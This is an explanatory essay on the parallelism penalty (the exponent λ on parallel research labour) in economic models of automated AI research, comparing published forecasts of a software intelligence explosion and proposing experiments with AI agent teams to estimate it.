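# Using multi-agent experiments to estimate the parallelism penalty in models of AI research output

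## What the exponent on parallel research labour measures

The parallelism penalty is the shortfall when an organisation adds researchers working in parallel and its research speeds up by a smaller factor than its headcount grows. Economists have allowed for it in models of growth since the 1990s. It matters for AI because AI companies now hand a growing part of their own research to AI systems, and they can start more copies of a system far faster than they can hire people. If a company goes from 100 AI researchers to 1,000, its research might go ten times as fast, four times as fast, or hardly faster at all. Forecasts of how quickly AI could improve itself depend partly on which of these happens. Forecasters usually express the speedup with the parallel exponent, λ (lambda). If the research workforce grows by a factor of n, research speeds up by a factor of n^λ.

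The AI researchers here are agents, language models that use tools to take actions, such as running code or starting an experiment, over many steps until they finish a task. An agent team is several agents working on one project, usually with some arrangement for dividing the work and merging the results. The number of agents could become very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model produces roughly half a million tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day, so the paper calculates that this output is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level agents that cost no more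 to run than today's.

### The law of motion

Most of these forecasts start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write it for AI software as follows, leaving aside some constants of scale:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and techniques that get more out of a given stock of hardware, and dS/dt is its rate of change. The constant a only sets the units. R is research input, which combines L, the cognitive labour of people or AI systems developing improvements, and C, the computing power used to test them. The labour share α is the weight on labour relative to computing power. Idea difficulty, β, governs how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Dividing both sides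 by S gives the growth rate, a × R^λ × S^(−β). If β were zero, constant research input would produce the same percentage growth forever. At β = 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate from a given research input by about 16%.

The exponents are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. It is the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic axes. For a power function, that slope is constant and equals the exponent, so at λ = 0.6 a laboratory with 1% more research input makes progress about 0.6% faster, whether it started with ten researchers or ten thousand.

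At that value, which Davidson and Houlden use, twice the researchers give 1.52 times the rate of progress, ten times give 4.0 and a hundred times give 15.8. The company that went from 100 AI researchers to 1,000 would quadruple its rate of progress. Other published values are much lower or much higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from about 0.4, a figure from the history of the chess program Stockfish. With that exponent, ten times the researchers give 2.5 times the rate of progress. Chan and colleagues use a central value of 1.40, which would mean that progress speeds up more than in proportion to the number of researchers, so ten times the researchers give 25 times the rate.

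The figures for λ = 0.6 assume that research input as a whole grows tenfold, so that computing power for experiments keeps up with the headcount. If computing power (C) stays fixed and α is 0.5, the exponent on labour alone is λ × α = 0.3, and ten times the researchers only double the pace. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation for simplicity, so their λ applies directly to labour. *GATE* applies λ to spending. It multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, an allowance for how far extra spending turns into extra labour, to get 0.14. Because λ applies to a different quantity in each case, anyone comparing estimates has to check which one was used.

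### Why ten researchers are not worth ten

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) begins by contrasting research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a laboratory that doubles its staff may not, because an idea is as useful to a thousand people as to one, and discovering it again adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Research can fall short at each of these steps, and a single exponent covers all of them.

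Duplication is effort lost because several researchers find the same thing. It gets worse as researchers are added, even if nobody is careless. If each researcher blindly picks one of a hundred equally promising ideas, ten researchers will cover between nine and ten different ideas on average, a hundred will cover 63, and a thousand will cover practically all of them. The last tenfold increase in researchers covers only about 1.6 times as many ideas. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three laboratories of AI agents running in parallel with a single laboratory working in sequence. The parallel laboratories reached given levels of accuracy in less clock time, but they cost about $280 against $92, and some of their exploration was redundant. The comparison covers only one threefold increase, which is too little to estimate an exponent.

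Researchers can avoid duplication by talking to each other, but this adds coordination overhead, which is the time (and for agents the tokens) that a team spends on communicating, merging work and repairing conflicts. Under Brooks's law, which Frederick Brooks formulated in 1975 about software projects, this overhead grows with the square of the team's size. If everyone must keep in touch with everyone else, ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A manager who relays messages cuts the number of links sharply but becomes a bottleneck. Beyond some size, an extra member may take more time from the others than they contribute, which slows progress and makes the exponent negative at that point.

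Some work cannot be divided because one step needs the result of the step before. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want it to be twice as productive ten minutes from now. They will fail however many of today's engineers they bring in, because somebody has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same constraint. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. The classical statement of this limit is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to agents. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, N workers finish it 1/((1−p) + p/N) times as fast as one. If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast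 as one.

Amdahl's law and the power law make quite different predictions, but they are indistinguishable if one looks only at teams of around a hundred researchers. The table compares them, starting from one researcher. The last column gives the local exponent, the percentage gain in pace from 1% more researchers at that team size.

| Researchers at once | Speed-up at λ = 0.6 | Speed-up with 5% of work in sequence | Local exponent with 5% in sequence |
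|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 63.1 | 19.6 | 0.02 |

Trammell's main objection to the standard models is that they follow the second column indefinitely. Each doubling of a company's researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many it already has, so a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. He thinks today's tools limit how much effort a project can absorb, and that the limit rises only as "parallelization technology" improves. By this he means ways to divide, coordinate and integrate work, such as Anthropic's agent teams. Chan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the formula implies infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time, which cannot be right, and that the evidence for it comes from periods when growth was a few percent a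 year.

A constant exponent may fit well enough over the range where anyone has data. Trammell believes that a lack of researchers, and seldom a lack of ways to use them, has historically held technology back. But if the ceiling has rarely limited research, the historical record provides little evidence of where it lies, and it would begin to matter in a jump from thousands of researchers to millions.

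The size of the penalty also depends on what counts as output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law with the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors often take on more problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. A thousand agents fixing a thousand unrelated bugs may show hardly any penalty. The λ in the forecasts applies to the pace at which one body of technology advances, which is harder to speed up by adding agents.

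### Harder ideas and scarce compute

People also use "diminishing returns" to mean idea difficulty, which is a separate effect. λ describes how the pace of progress changes when more researchers work on the same state of the art at the same time, while β describes how it changes for a team of constant size as the state of the art advances. In principle, one could measure λ by holding the technology fixed, doubling the team and comparing the pace, and β by keeping the team the same size and watching the pace decline. Historical data don't provide either comparison, because the number of researchers and the level of technology have usually risen together. A field whose progress stayed level while its staff multiplied may have run out of easy ideas, or its newcomers may have got in each other's way.

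Limited experimental compute can also lower the measured exponent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same law of motion, with λ at most 1 as "a potential parallelization penalty", but replace the simple product of labour and compute with a function whose elasticity of substitution sets how easily one can replace the other. Researchers can make up for missing compute by designing better experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, adding researchers without compute soon adds little to research input. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5. Ten times the researchers on the same compute then raise research input by a factor of 1.82, and no number of researchers can double it. An estimate that ignored compute would give a parallel exponent of 0.26, even if the researchers duplicated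 no work and λ was exactly 1.

It is unsettled whether research labour can replace compute at AI companies. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured raw compute, they got 2.58, which means that labour could readily replace it. When they instead measured the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that labour could not replace compute. They had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and they advise caution about both results. Limited compute also slowed agents in the *AgentRxiv* comparison, where each paper took about 7% longer when three laboratories ran at once because they shared computing resources. That slowdown is unrelated to how well the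 agents divided their ideas.

### One fast researcher against ten

A company with ten times the cognitive labour may have ten times as many researchers, or the same researchers each thinking ten times as fast. The faster researchers are more productive. A researcher who works at ten times the speed can do whatever ten colleagues could do in the same hours by taking their tasks in turn. She doesn't need meetings to coordinate those tasks, and she knows what she has already tried. She can also complete ten dependent steps in the time each colleague would need for one, which the ten cannot do however well they cooperate. If everything in the laboratory ran ten times as fast, including experiments, progress would also be ten times as fast, whatever the value of λ.

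Davidson and Houlden apply this to a scenario in which AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the compute for experiments stays the same. Both λ (0.6) and the labour share (0.5) apply to the number of copies, so the copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. Only the labour share applies to the faster thinking, which contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they speed up progress about 15 times. If the extra speed were treated as more copies, 900 in place of each researcher, the result would be 7.7. The labour share still applies to speed because fast thinkers have to wait for their experiments, and they lose much of their advantage when waiting fills most of the schedule. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more.

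Chan and colleagues expect that AI research would slow dramatically if human researchers were "ten times fewer or slower". On Davidson and Houlden's numbers, having ten times fewer researchers would halve the pace of research, while having researchers who were ten times slower would cut it to less than a third.

Better software can supply the extra labour by making models more efficient or more capable. An improvement that reduces the compute a model needs lets a company run more copies on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such gains to population growth, and the parallel exponent applies to them. It is less clear how to treat an improvement that makes each copy cleverer, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may never do the work of one exceptional researcher. Most models of research output convert such an improvement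 into an equivalent number of copies, a step that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

Agents make λ easier to estimate, because an experimenter can start teams of one, ten and a hundred identical agents with the same compute for experiments and see how far each team gets. No one can do this with a company's human staff. Trammell proposes such an experiment, in which growing populations of agents try to make a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently over a fixed period. The main problem he identifies is that a larger team uses up the easy improvements sooner and spends the rest of the period on harder ones. Its final score therefore understates what the extra agents contributed, and the experimenter will mistake the effect of idea difficulty for a parallelism penalty unless they correct for it.

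## Where forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use the exponent

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the stock of hardware fixed. AI systems do research, the research makes them more productive, and the improved systems do the next round faster. Much of the extra research labour comes from running more copies of a model at the same time, so the parallel exponent affects both how much research speeds up when AI systems first take it over and whether research keeps speeding up afterwards.

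### The feedback loop in the Forethought model

In a paper that the research group Forethought published in August 2025, Davidson and Houlden start their simulation from the scenario described earlier, in which 30 faster-thinking AI copies replace each researcher and compute stays constant. From then on, no human step delays the work. Cognitive labour is proportional to the level of software, so each time that level doubles, the company has twice as much labour for the next improvement.

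Putting that assumption into the law of motion from the previous section gives the growth rate of software as a function of its own level:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Each doubling of software therefore has two opposite effects on the growth rate. Twice the labour multiplies it by 2^(λα), which is 1.23 at the paper's central values of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5. Harder ideas multiply it by 2^(−β). Davidson and Houlden do not estimate β directly, but their other central values imply that it is 0.25, which gives a factor of 0.84. The two together come to 1.035, so software grows 3.5% faster after each doubling. The same result can be written as a rule for how long the doublings take:

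next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

At the central values each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the one before.

The paper then rewrites this rule with two combined parameters. The first, p, is λα, the exponent on labour alone, with a central value of 0.3 and a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The second, r, is λα/β, with a central value of 1.2. It measures the returns to software R&D, or how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles (200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100 people working for a year). The multiplier on the doubling time is then 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a constant percentage rate. A larger p makes the pace change faster in either direction. When r is 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after about eleven doublings of software at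 p = 0.15, between five and six at p = 0.3, and about three at p = 0.6.

If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by setting a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then begins to slow.

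The authors run many simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, and r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

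### What happens when only λ moves

Davidson and Houlden call the diminishing returns to parallel labour (λ) "less important" than their other three parameters. That is true of their simulation, but the equations are very sensitive to λ when α stays at 0.5 and β at 0.25. The table below is calculated from those equations. Only the speed-up and the value of r in its 0.6 row appear in the paper.

| λ | Initial speed-up | r | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Days for the first ten doublings |
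|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.07 | about 140 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 0.8 | 1.04 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.0 | 1.00 | about 70 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.97 | about 50 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 1.4 | 0.93 | about 40 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.87 | about 20 |

The initial speed-up varies less across rows than it otherwise would because faster thinking contributes the same factor of 5.5 in each. The last column ignores the ceiling and starts from a doubling time of three months, the paper's assumption about recent software progress. At that pace, ten doublings would take two and a half years.

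The break-even value is λ = 0.5, which is close to the central estimate. At *GATE*'s starting value of 0.4, progress in this model would slow. Even then, the initial speed-up is so large that the first ten doublings, equivalent to several years of progress, take only about 100 days. λ also affects how long any acceleration lasts. With the ceiling included, an r that starts at 1.8 falls to 1 after 44% of the distance to the ceiling, while one that starts at 1.2 does so after 17%. On the paper's central estimate of that distance, those are roughly five and two factors of ten.

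Two features of the simulation hide this sensitivity. The first is that the initial speed-up does not come from λ alone, and the calculation that gives 15 is one of several methods. In a survey of five AI researchers that used the same scenario, the answers implied that software progress would speed up by a factor of 10 when the question was about the total and 28 when it was about separate sources of speed-up. Researchers told the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, that they would work 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. From this and some further assumptions, the project calculated a speed-up of 21. Davidson and Houlden set a range of 2 to 32, which includes every speed-up in the table.

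They also cite a thought experiment that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explored, about how much slower a company's progress would be if it had a thirtieth of its researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly. The central values imply 15 times slower. Asking about headcount alone is also a way to choose λ. Someone who believes that a thirtieth of the staff would make progress at half the pace has in effect picked λ = 0.4, and someone who believes that progress would be 3.3 times slower has picked 0.7. I doubt that anyone's intuition about such a company can distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 3.3, yet in the table the first gives an r of 0.8 and the second an r of 1.4.

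The simulation also draws p and r independently, although both contain λα. The authors raise this as a possible objection. They reply that their best evidence is about r itself, because r equals the growth rate of research output divided by the growth rate of research input, and historical data show both. If that evidence puts r at 2, a high draw of λα would suggest that β is high too, since otherwise r would not be 2.

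That reasoning is sound if the uncertainty is about the history that produced the data, but it has an odd consequence if the uncertainty is about AI labour. In the simulation, a milder parallelism penalty raises p and leaves r unchanged, so progress accelerates faster when r is above 1 and also declines faster when r is below 1. But β describes how hard the remaining ideas are, which doesn't depend on how well AI systems work in parallel. If they are worse at it than people, r therefore falls while β stays the same.

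### The ratio between two exponents

The history of software can reveal r because of how growth rates settle down. Imagine that the number of researchers and the level of software both grow at steady percentage rates, and leave aside growth in compute. Software growth can only stay steady if the push from extra researchers exactly cancels the drag from harder ideas:

λ(human) × α × growth of researchers = β × growth of software

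Dividing through gives

growth of software / growth of researchers = λ(human) × α / β = r(human)

The two growth rates determine the quotient on the right, but they cannot separate λ from β. After AI systems take over, the labour in the loop is theirs, and the value that governs acceleration is λ(AI) × α / β. If α and β carry over, then

r(AI) = r(human) × λ(AI) / λ(human)

So a forecaster who has a historical value of r needs to know only the ratio of the exponent for AI labour to the exponent for human labour. If r(human) is 1.2, the loop stops accelerating when the AI exponent is more than 17% below the human one. For a human exponent of 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, as in the table.

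Predicting whether progress accelerates therefore requires both λ for AI agents and the human exponent behind the historical data. Suppose researchers find that λ is exactly 0.6 for teams of AI agents. If the human exponent was also 0.6, r stays at 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the human exponent was 0.9, the same history implies that β is 0.375, so r for AI labour is 0.8 and progress slows. The initial speed-up from the 30-fold increase in copies can be calculated from the exponent for AI labour without any comparison to people.

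Davidson and Houlden do not make this correction. Their figure of 1.2 starts from an estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They multiply this by 2 because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and by about 1.45 for techniques applied after training, which gives 4. They then reduce the figure to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. None of the five adjustments concerns whether AI copies divide up research as well as people do. Several are larger than 17%, so an error in any of them could matter as much as the exponents.

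They draw r from a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal proportional intervals, and 58% of it lies above 1. Multiplying r by the ratio of the exponent for AI labour to the human one would change that share. It would fall to 48% if the AI exponent is 20% below the human one and to 27% if it is half the human one, and rise to 67% if it is 20% above.

The formula overstates the effect if part of the gain from better software comes as faster thinking, because λ does not apply to speed. The model counts software in parallel copies, so it converts a gain in speed into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. Doubling everyone's thinking speed multiplies progress by 2^α, while doubling the copies multiplies it by 2^(λα), so one doubling of speed counts as 1/λ doublings of software. That is 1.67 doublings at λ = 0.6 and 3.33 at λ = 0.3.

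Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute (the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of the software) might give a company 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and much more capable. Ignoring the gain in capability, the extra copies and speed together multiply progress by 16 at λ = 0.6 and by 5.6 at λ = 0.3. Halving λ therefore reduces the logarithm of the multiplier, which is what matters for the exponent, by 38% rather than by half.

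### A margin of 7%

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy institute GovAI, builds on its comparison between efficiency gains and population growth, described in the previous section, to ask whether recent AI progress is fast enough for an explosion. Tadepalli treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Every task is needed, and abundant work on one can only partly make up for scarce work on another, so both capability and efficiency have to keep improving.

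If efficiency improves alone, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck and growth is limited by the number of human researchers. If capability improves alone, the company spreads a fixed stock of AI labour over more and more tasks without getting any more of it. Tadepalli therefore derives two returns, both of which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

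Here η is how much a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency, μ is how much that improvement shrinks the share of human-only tasks, and σ is how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ were 0, tasks could not substitute for each other.

The level of AI technology has no natural unit, so neither formula can be calculated from its separate parts, but each can be calculated as a ratio of growth rates, by the same argument as for r. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. He gives half the weight to the reduction in compute for running models, which he considers the most relevant, and gets 0.92 a year in logarithmic units. He divides this by the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, which is 0.86 a year in the same units, or about 2.4-fold, and gets efficiency returns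 of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon from METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. To estimate how research work is spread over long and short tasks, he uses the times that skilled professionals needed for METR's tasks. These suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

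Efficiency is therefore the harder condition to meet, and it exceeds the threshold only slightly. When Tadepalli draws each input at random from a range covering the published evidence, the capability condition holds in 85% of draws, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether a draw meets both conditions, more than all the other inputs combined.

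λ is not among the inputs he varies. It appears in both conditions, but it cancels when he replaces them with ratios of growth rates, and those growth rates come from a period when nearly all the research labour was human. The calculation is valid for AI labour only if the exponent is the same. If it is 7% lower, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to just below 1. The capability returns would survive a reduction of up to 71%.

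Applying the ratio to Tadepalli's random draws shows the sensitivity better than applying it to the central value alone. The efficiency returns are approximately log-normal (their logarithm follows a bell curve), with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If the exponent for AI labour is 20% below the human one, the share of draws in which the efficiency condition holds falls from 56% to about 36%. If it is half the human one, the share is about 8%. These reductions are larger than those for Davidson and Houlden because Tadepalli's estimate has less spread and a central value closer to 1.

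His model leaves out compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also never reaches full automation, because humans always do some share of the tasks. It best suits the period of partial automation, when the labour force includes both people and agents and the relevant exponent would presumably be a mixture of the exponents for each.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

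Tadepalli adopted tasks as his unit because the standard law of motion adds up all research labour into one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. In his example, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and I think most people who have done research would too.

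A lower λ raises N, the number of students needed to match a stronger researcher, but N is finite for any λ above zero. Suppose Radford advances the field 100 times as fast as one student. Matching him takes about 2,200 students at λ = 0.6 and about 4.6 million at λ = 0.3. An agent experiment could measure λ accurately for teams of ten to a thousand agents, but using that value to predict the output of a million agents could still be misleading if the problem is one that none of them can solve.

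The objection applies to the step where the Forethought model converts capability into copies. Experiments with small models suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of parallel copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2 and acknowledge that the conversion is speculative. As a check, they also estimate r from efficiency improvements alone, which avoids the conversion, and get a range of roughly 1 to 2. So acceleration still looks possible even if copies cannot replace talent, but the case for it is weaker.

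Tadepalli's model only partly answers the objection. In it, no amount of AI labour can do a task beyond AI's capability, as with the students. But within a task that AI can do, quantity can still substitute for quality, so enough adequate performances are worth as much as an outstanding one. He acknowledges this assumption and argues that it is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

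### The threshold in the Elasticity Institute's calculation

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, ask a slightly different question. They want to know whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They multiply three elasticities, and progress is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

return to R&D × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms

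The first term is λ/β, which plays the same role as r. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so this term is 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The historical relationship between compute and that score gives 6.5 for the third term. The second term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means progress sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

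They compare this with a rough observation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase comes to 9% per point. The authors think that the engineers overestimate the gain, and that research effort as a whole responds less than individual productivity does. They conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself during that period. They also expect that the response has been rising, and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

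The parallel exponent enters through the first term. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that human researchers, automated researchers and experimental compute combine into a single quantity, R&D effort, all of which acts on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. This assumption lets them use historical data on people to predict the effect of AI labour, and it fixes the ratio of the exponent for AI labour to the exponent for human labour at 1. If the exponent for AI labour were 20% lower, the return to R&D would be 0.8 and each point on the index would have to raise research effort by 19%. For the observed 9% to be enough, the exponent for AI labour would have to be about 1.8 times the human one. The data they would like to have include experiments that vary the amount of research labour, perhaps with AI in place of people.

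The next table puts the estimates on one scale, where a figure above 1 means that progress accelerates. The last two columns are calculated from the published values, assuming that only the ratio of the exponents changes.

| Estimate | Published value | Value if AI's exponent is 20% lower | Ratio of AI to human exponent at which acceleration begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, returns to software R&D | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
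| *Efficiency vs Capability*, efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability*, capability returns | 3.45 | 2.76 | 0.29 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, product of three terms | about 0.56 | 0.45 | about 1.8 |

Other published estimates of the returns to software research vary more widely. Those Tadepalli collects include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language-model figure would fall below 1 only if the exponent for AI labour were more than 47% lower than the human one, while the chess figure would reach 1 only if the AI exponent were about 20% higher. Even if an experiment on agent teams could establish only whether the ratio of the AI exponent to the human one is nearer to 0.5 or to 1, it would show whether the figures for language models and computer vision, and both of the central estimates near 1, stay above the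 threshold. The chess figure would be below it in either case.

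## Estimates from human researchers, and why they may not carry over to AI copies

To compare AI labour with human labour, a forecaster needs a value of the exponent λ for people. Economists have used λ mostly to judge whether countries spend enough on research, and their estimates range from about 0.1 to well above 1.

### How the exponent entered growth economics

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, which is the law of motion with λ = 1 and β = 0. Jones (1995) argued that the history of the industrialised economies contradicts this. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research institute Epoch AI, shows the size of the mismatch with US data. Research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or nearly thirtyfold in all, while total factor productivity (output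 per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by an average of 1.41% a year. Under Romer's model, productivity growth should have been almost thirty times faster at the end of the period than at the start.

Jones let both exponents vary, so duplication and harder ideas could each account for part of the shortfall. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, called duplication the "stepping on toes" effect, a name *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still uses. Under a power law, one more researcher adds λ times what the average researcher contributes, or 60% of the average at λ = 0.6. A company may not notice this when it hires, because the new researcher makes as many discoveries as anyone else, some of which other people would have made anyway.

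Jones and Williams asked whether countries do too little research, which they could answer without a precise λ. They showed that the returns economists usually measure understate the benefit to society even after allowing for duplication. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) then simulated an economy and found that it invested too little in research unless duplication was extremely severe and interest rates were very high. That conclusion holds for a wide range of values of λ, but a forecast of self-improving AI may not, since in the Forethought model 0.4 and 0.6 lie on opposite sides of the threshold for acceleration.

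Other economists estimated the exponent directly, often by counting patents. An appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists their results, most of which are low. Samuel Kortum's estimates for the United States lie between 0.12 and 0.3, and a study of international data by Yasser Abdih and Frederick Joutz gives 0.21. In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, Porter and Stern (2000) compared patenting across the wealthy OECD countries and got estimates from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the specification. They also found that research becomes more productive in proportion to the stock of existing ideas, which corresponds to a β of about zero.

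Patent counts are an unreliable measure of research output. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the counts without any change in research, so an analyst who uses them may estimate a λ far below the true value. They also mention a 2020 meta-analysis by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves, which pooled independent estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input.

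*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known recent work on the subject, instead models economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. This sets λ to 1, so any shortfall in growth counts as a fall in productivity. It estimates a β of 3.1 for the US economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from that figure but prefers to allow for some duplication, so it lowers both exponents by about a quarter, to λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. It also offers a version in which ideas do not get harder to find and growth rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. US history is compatible with many pairs of λ and β, which leaves room for these different choices.

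### Many values of λ fit the same history

Under steady growth, the growth rates of researchers and technology determine only the ratio λ/β, as the derivation of r showed. The four rows of the table below have different values of λ and β but the same r of 0.3. In every row, researchers grow by 5.15% a year and technology by about 1.5%, so the four histories are identical. The number of researchers then suddenly becomes a hundred times larger and continues to grow at 5.15% a year. The figures follow from the law of motion.

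| λ | β that gives the same history | Pace just after the increase, relative to before | Technology after 1 year, relative to no increase | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 16 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 100 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.33 | 4.4 | 460 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

With r fixed, the eventual gain is the same in every row, and λ only determines how soon it arrives. The timing may matter little to an economist studying decades of gradual growth, but it is central to predicting what happens in the year after AI copies take over research. Data from before the jump contain no information about this timing.

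Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate the two exponents separately anyway, using Bloom and colleagues' US series. They added random fluctuations to the law of motion and searched for the parameters that made the observed history most likely. The best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. They could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. Of 100 bootstrap refits, six gave a negative λ. They estimated the ratio of the exponents, r, much more precisely. Among the fits with a positive λ, it had a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.056.

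They explain the failure with a rule of thumb. If the logarithms of research input and technology have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for separating λ from β is the actual size multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the US series ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. Another century of steady growth would hardly help, but a sudden change in the number of researchers would help a great deal if its cause were unrelated to how promising the research looked. None of the estimates described here comes from such a change.

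### Chess, where the input moved up and down

The best available estimate comes from Stockfish, the chess program behind *GATE*'s 0.4. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which publishes the number of tests completed each day. That number has risen and fallen a good deal while the program kept improving. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's chess ratings into a measure of efficiency, meaning how much less computing it needs to reach a given strength. From 255 readings between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β = 0.48. This time they could reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004).

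Tests per day count experiments, though, and Fishtest does not record how many people thought of the changes or how long they spent. The measured input is closer to C, the computing power for experiments, than to L, the cognitive labour, in the law of motion. A forecaster who applies 0.4 to AI researchers assumes that labour and testing have the same exponent.

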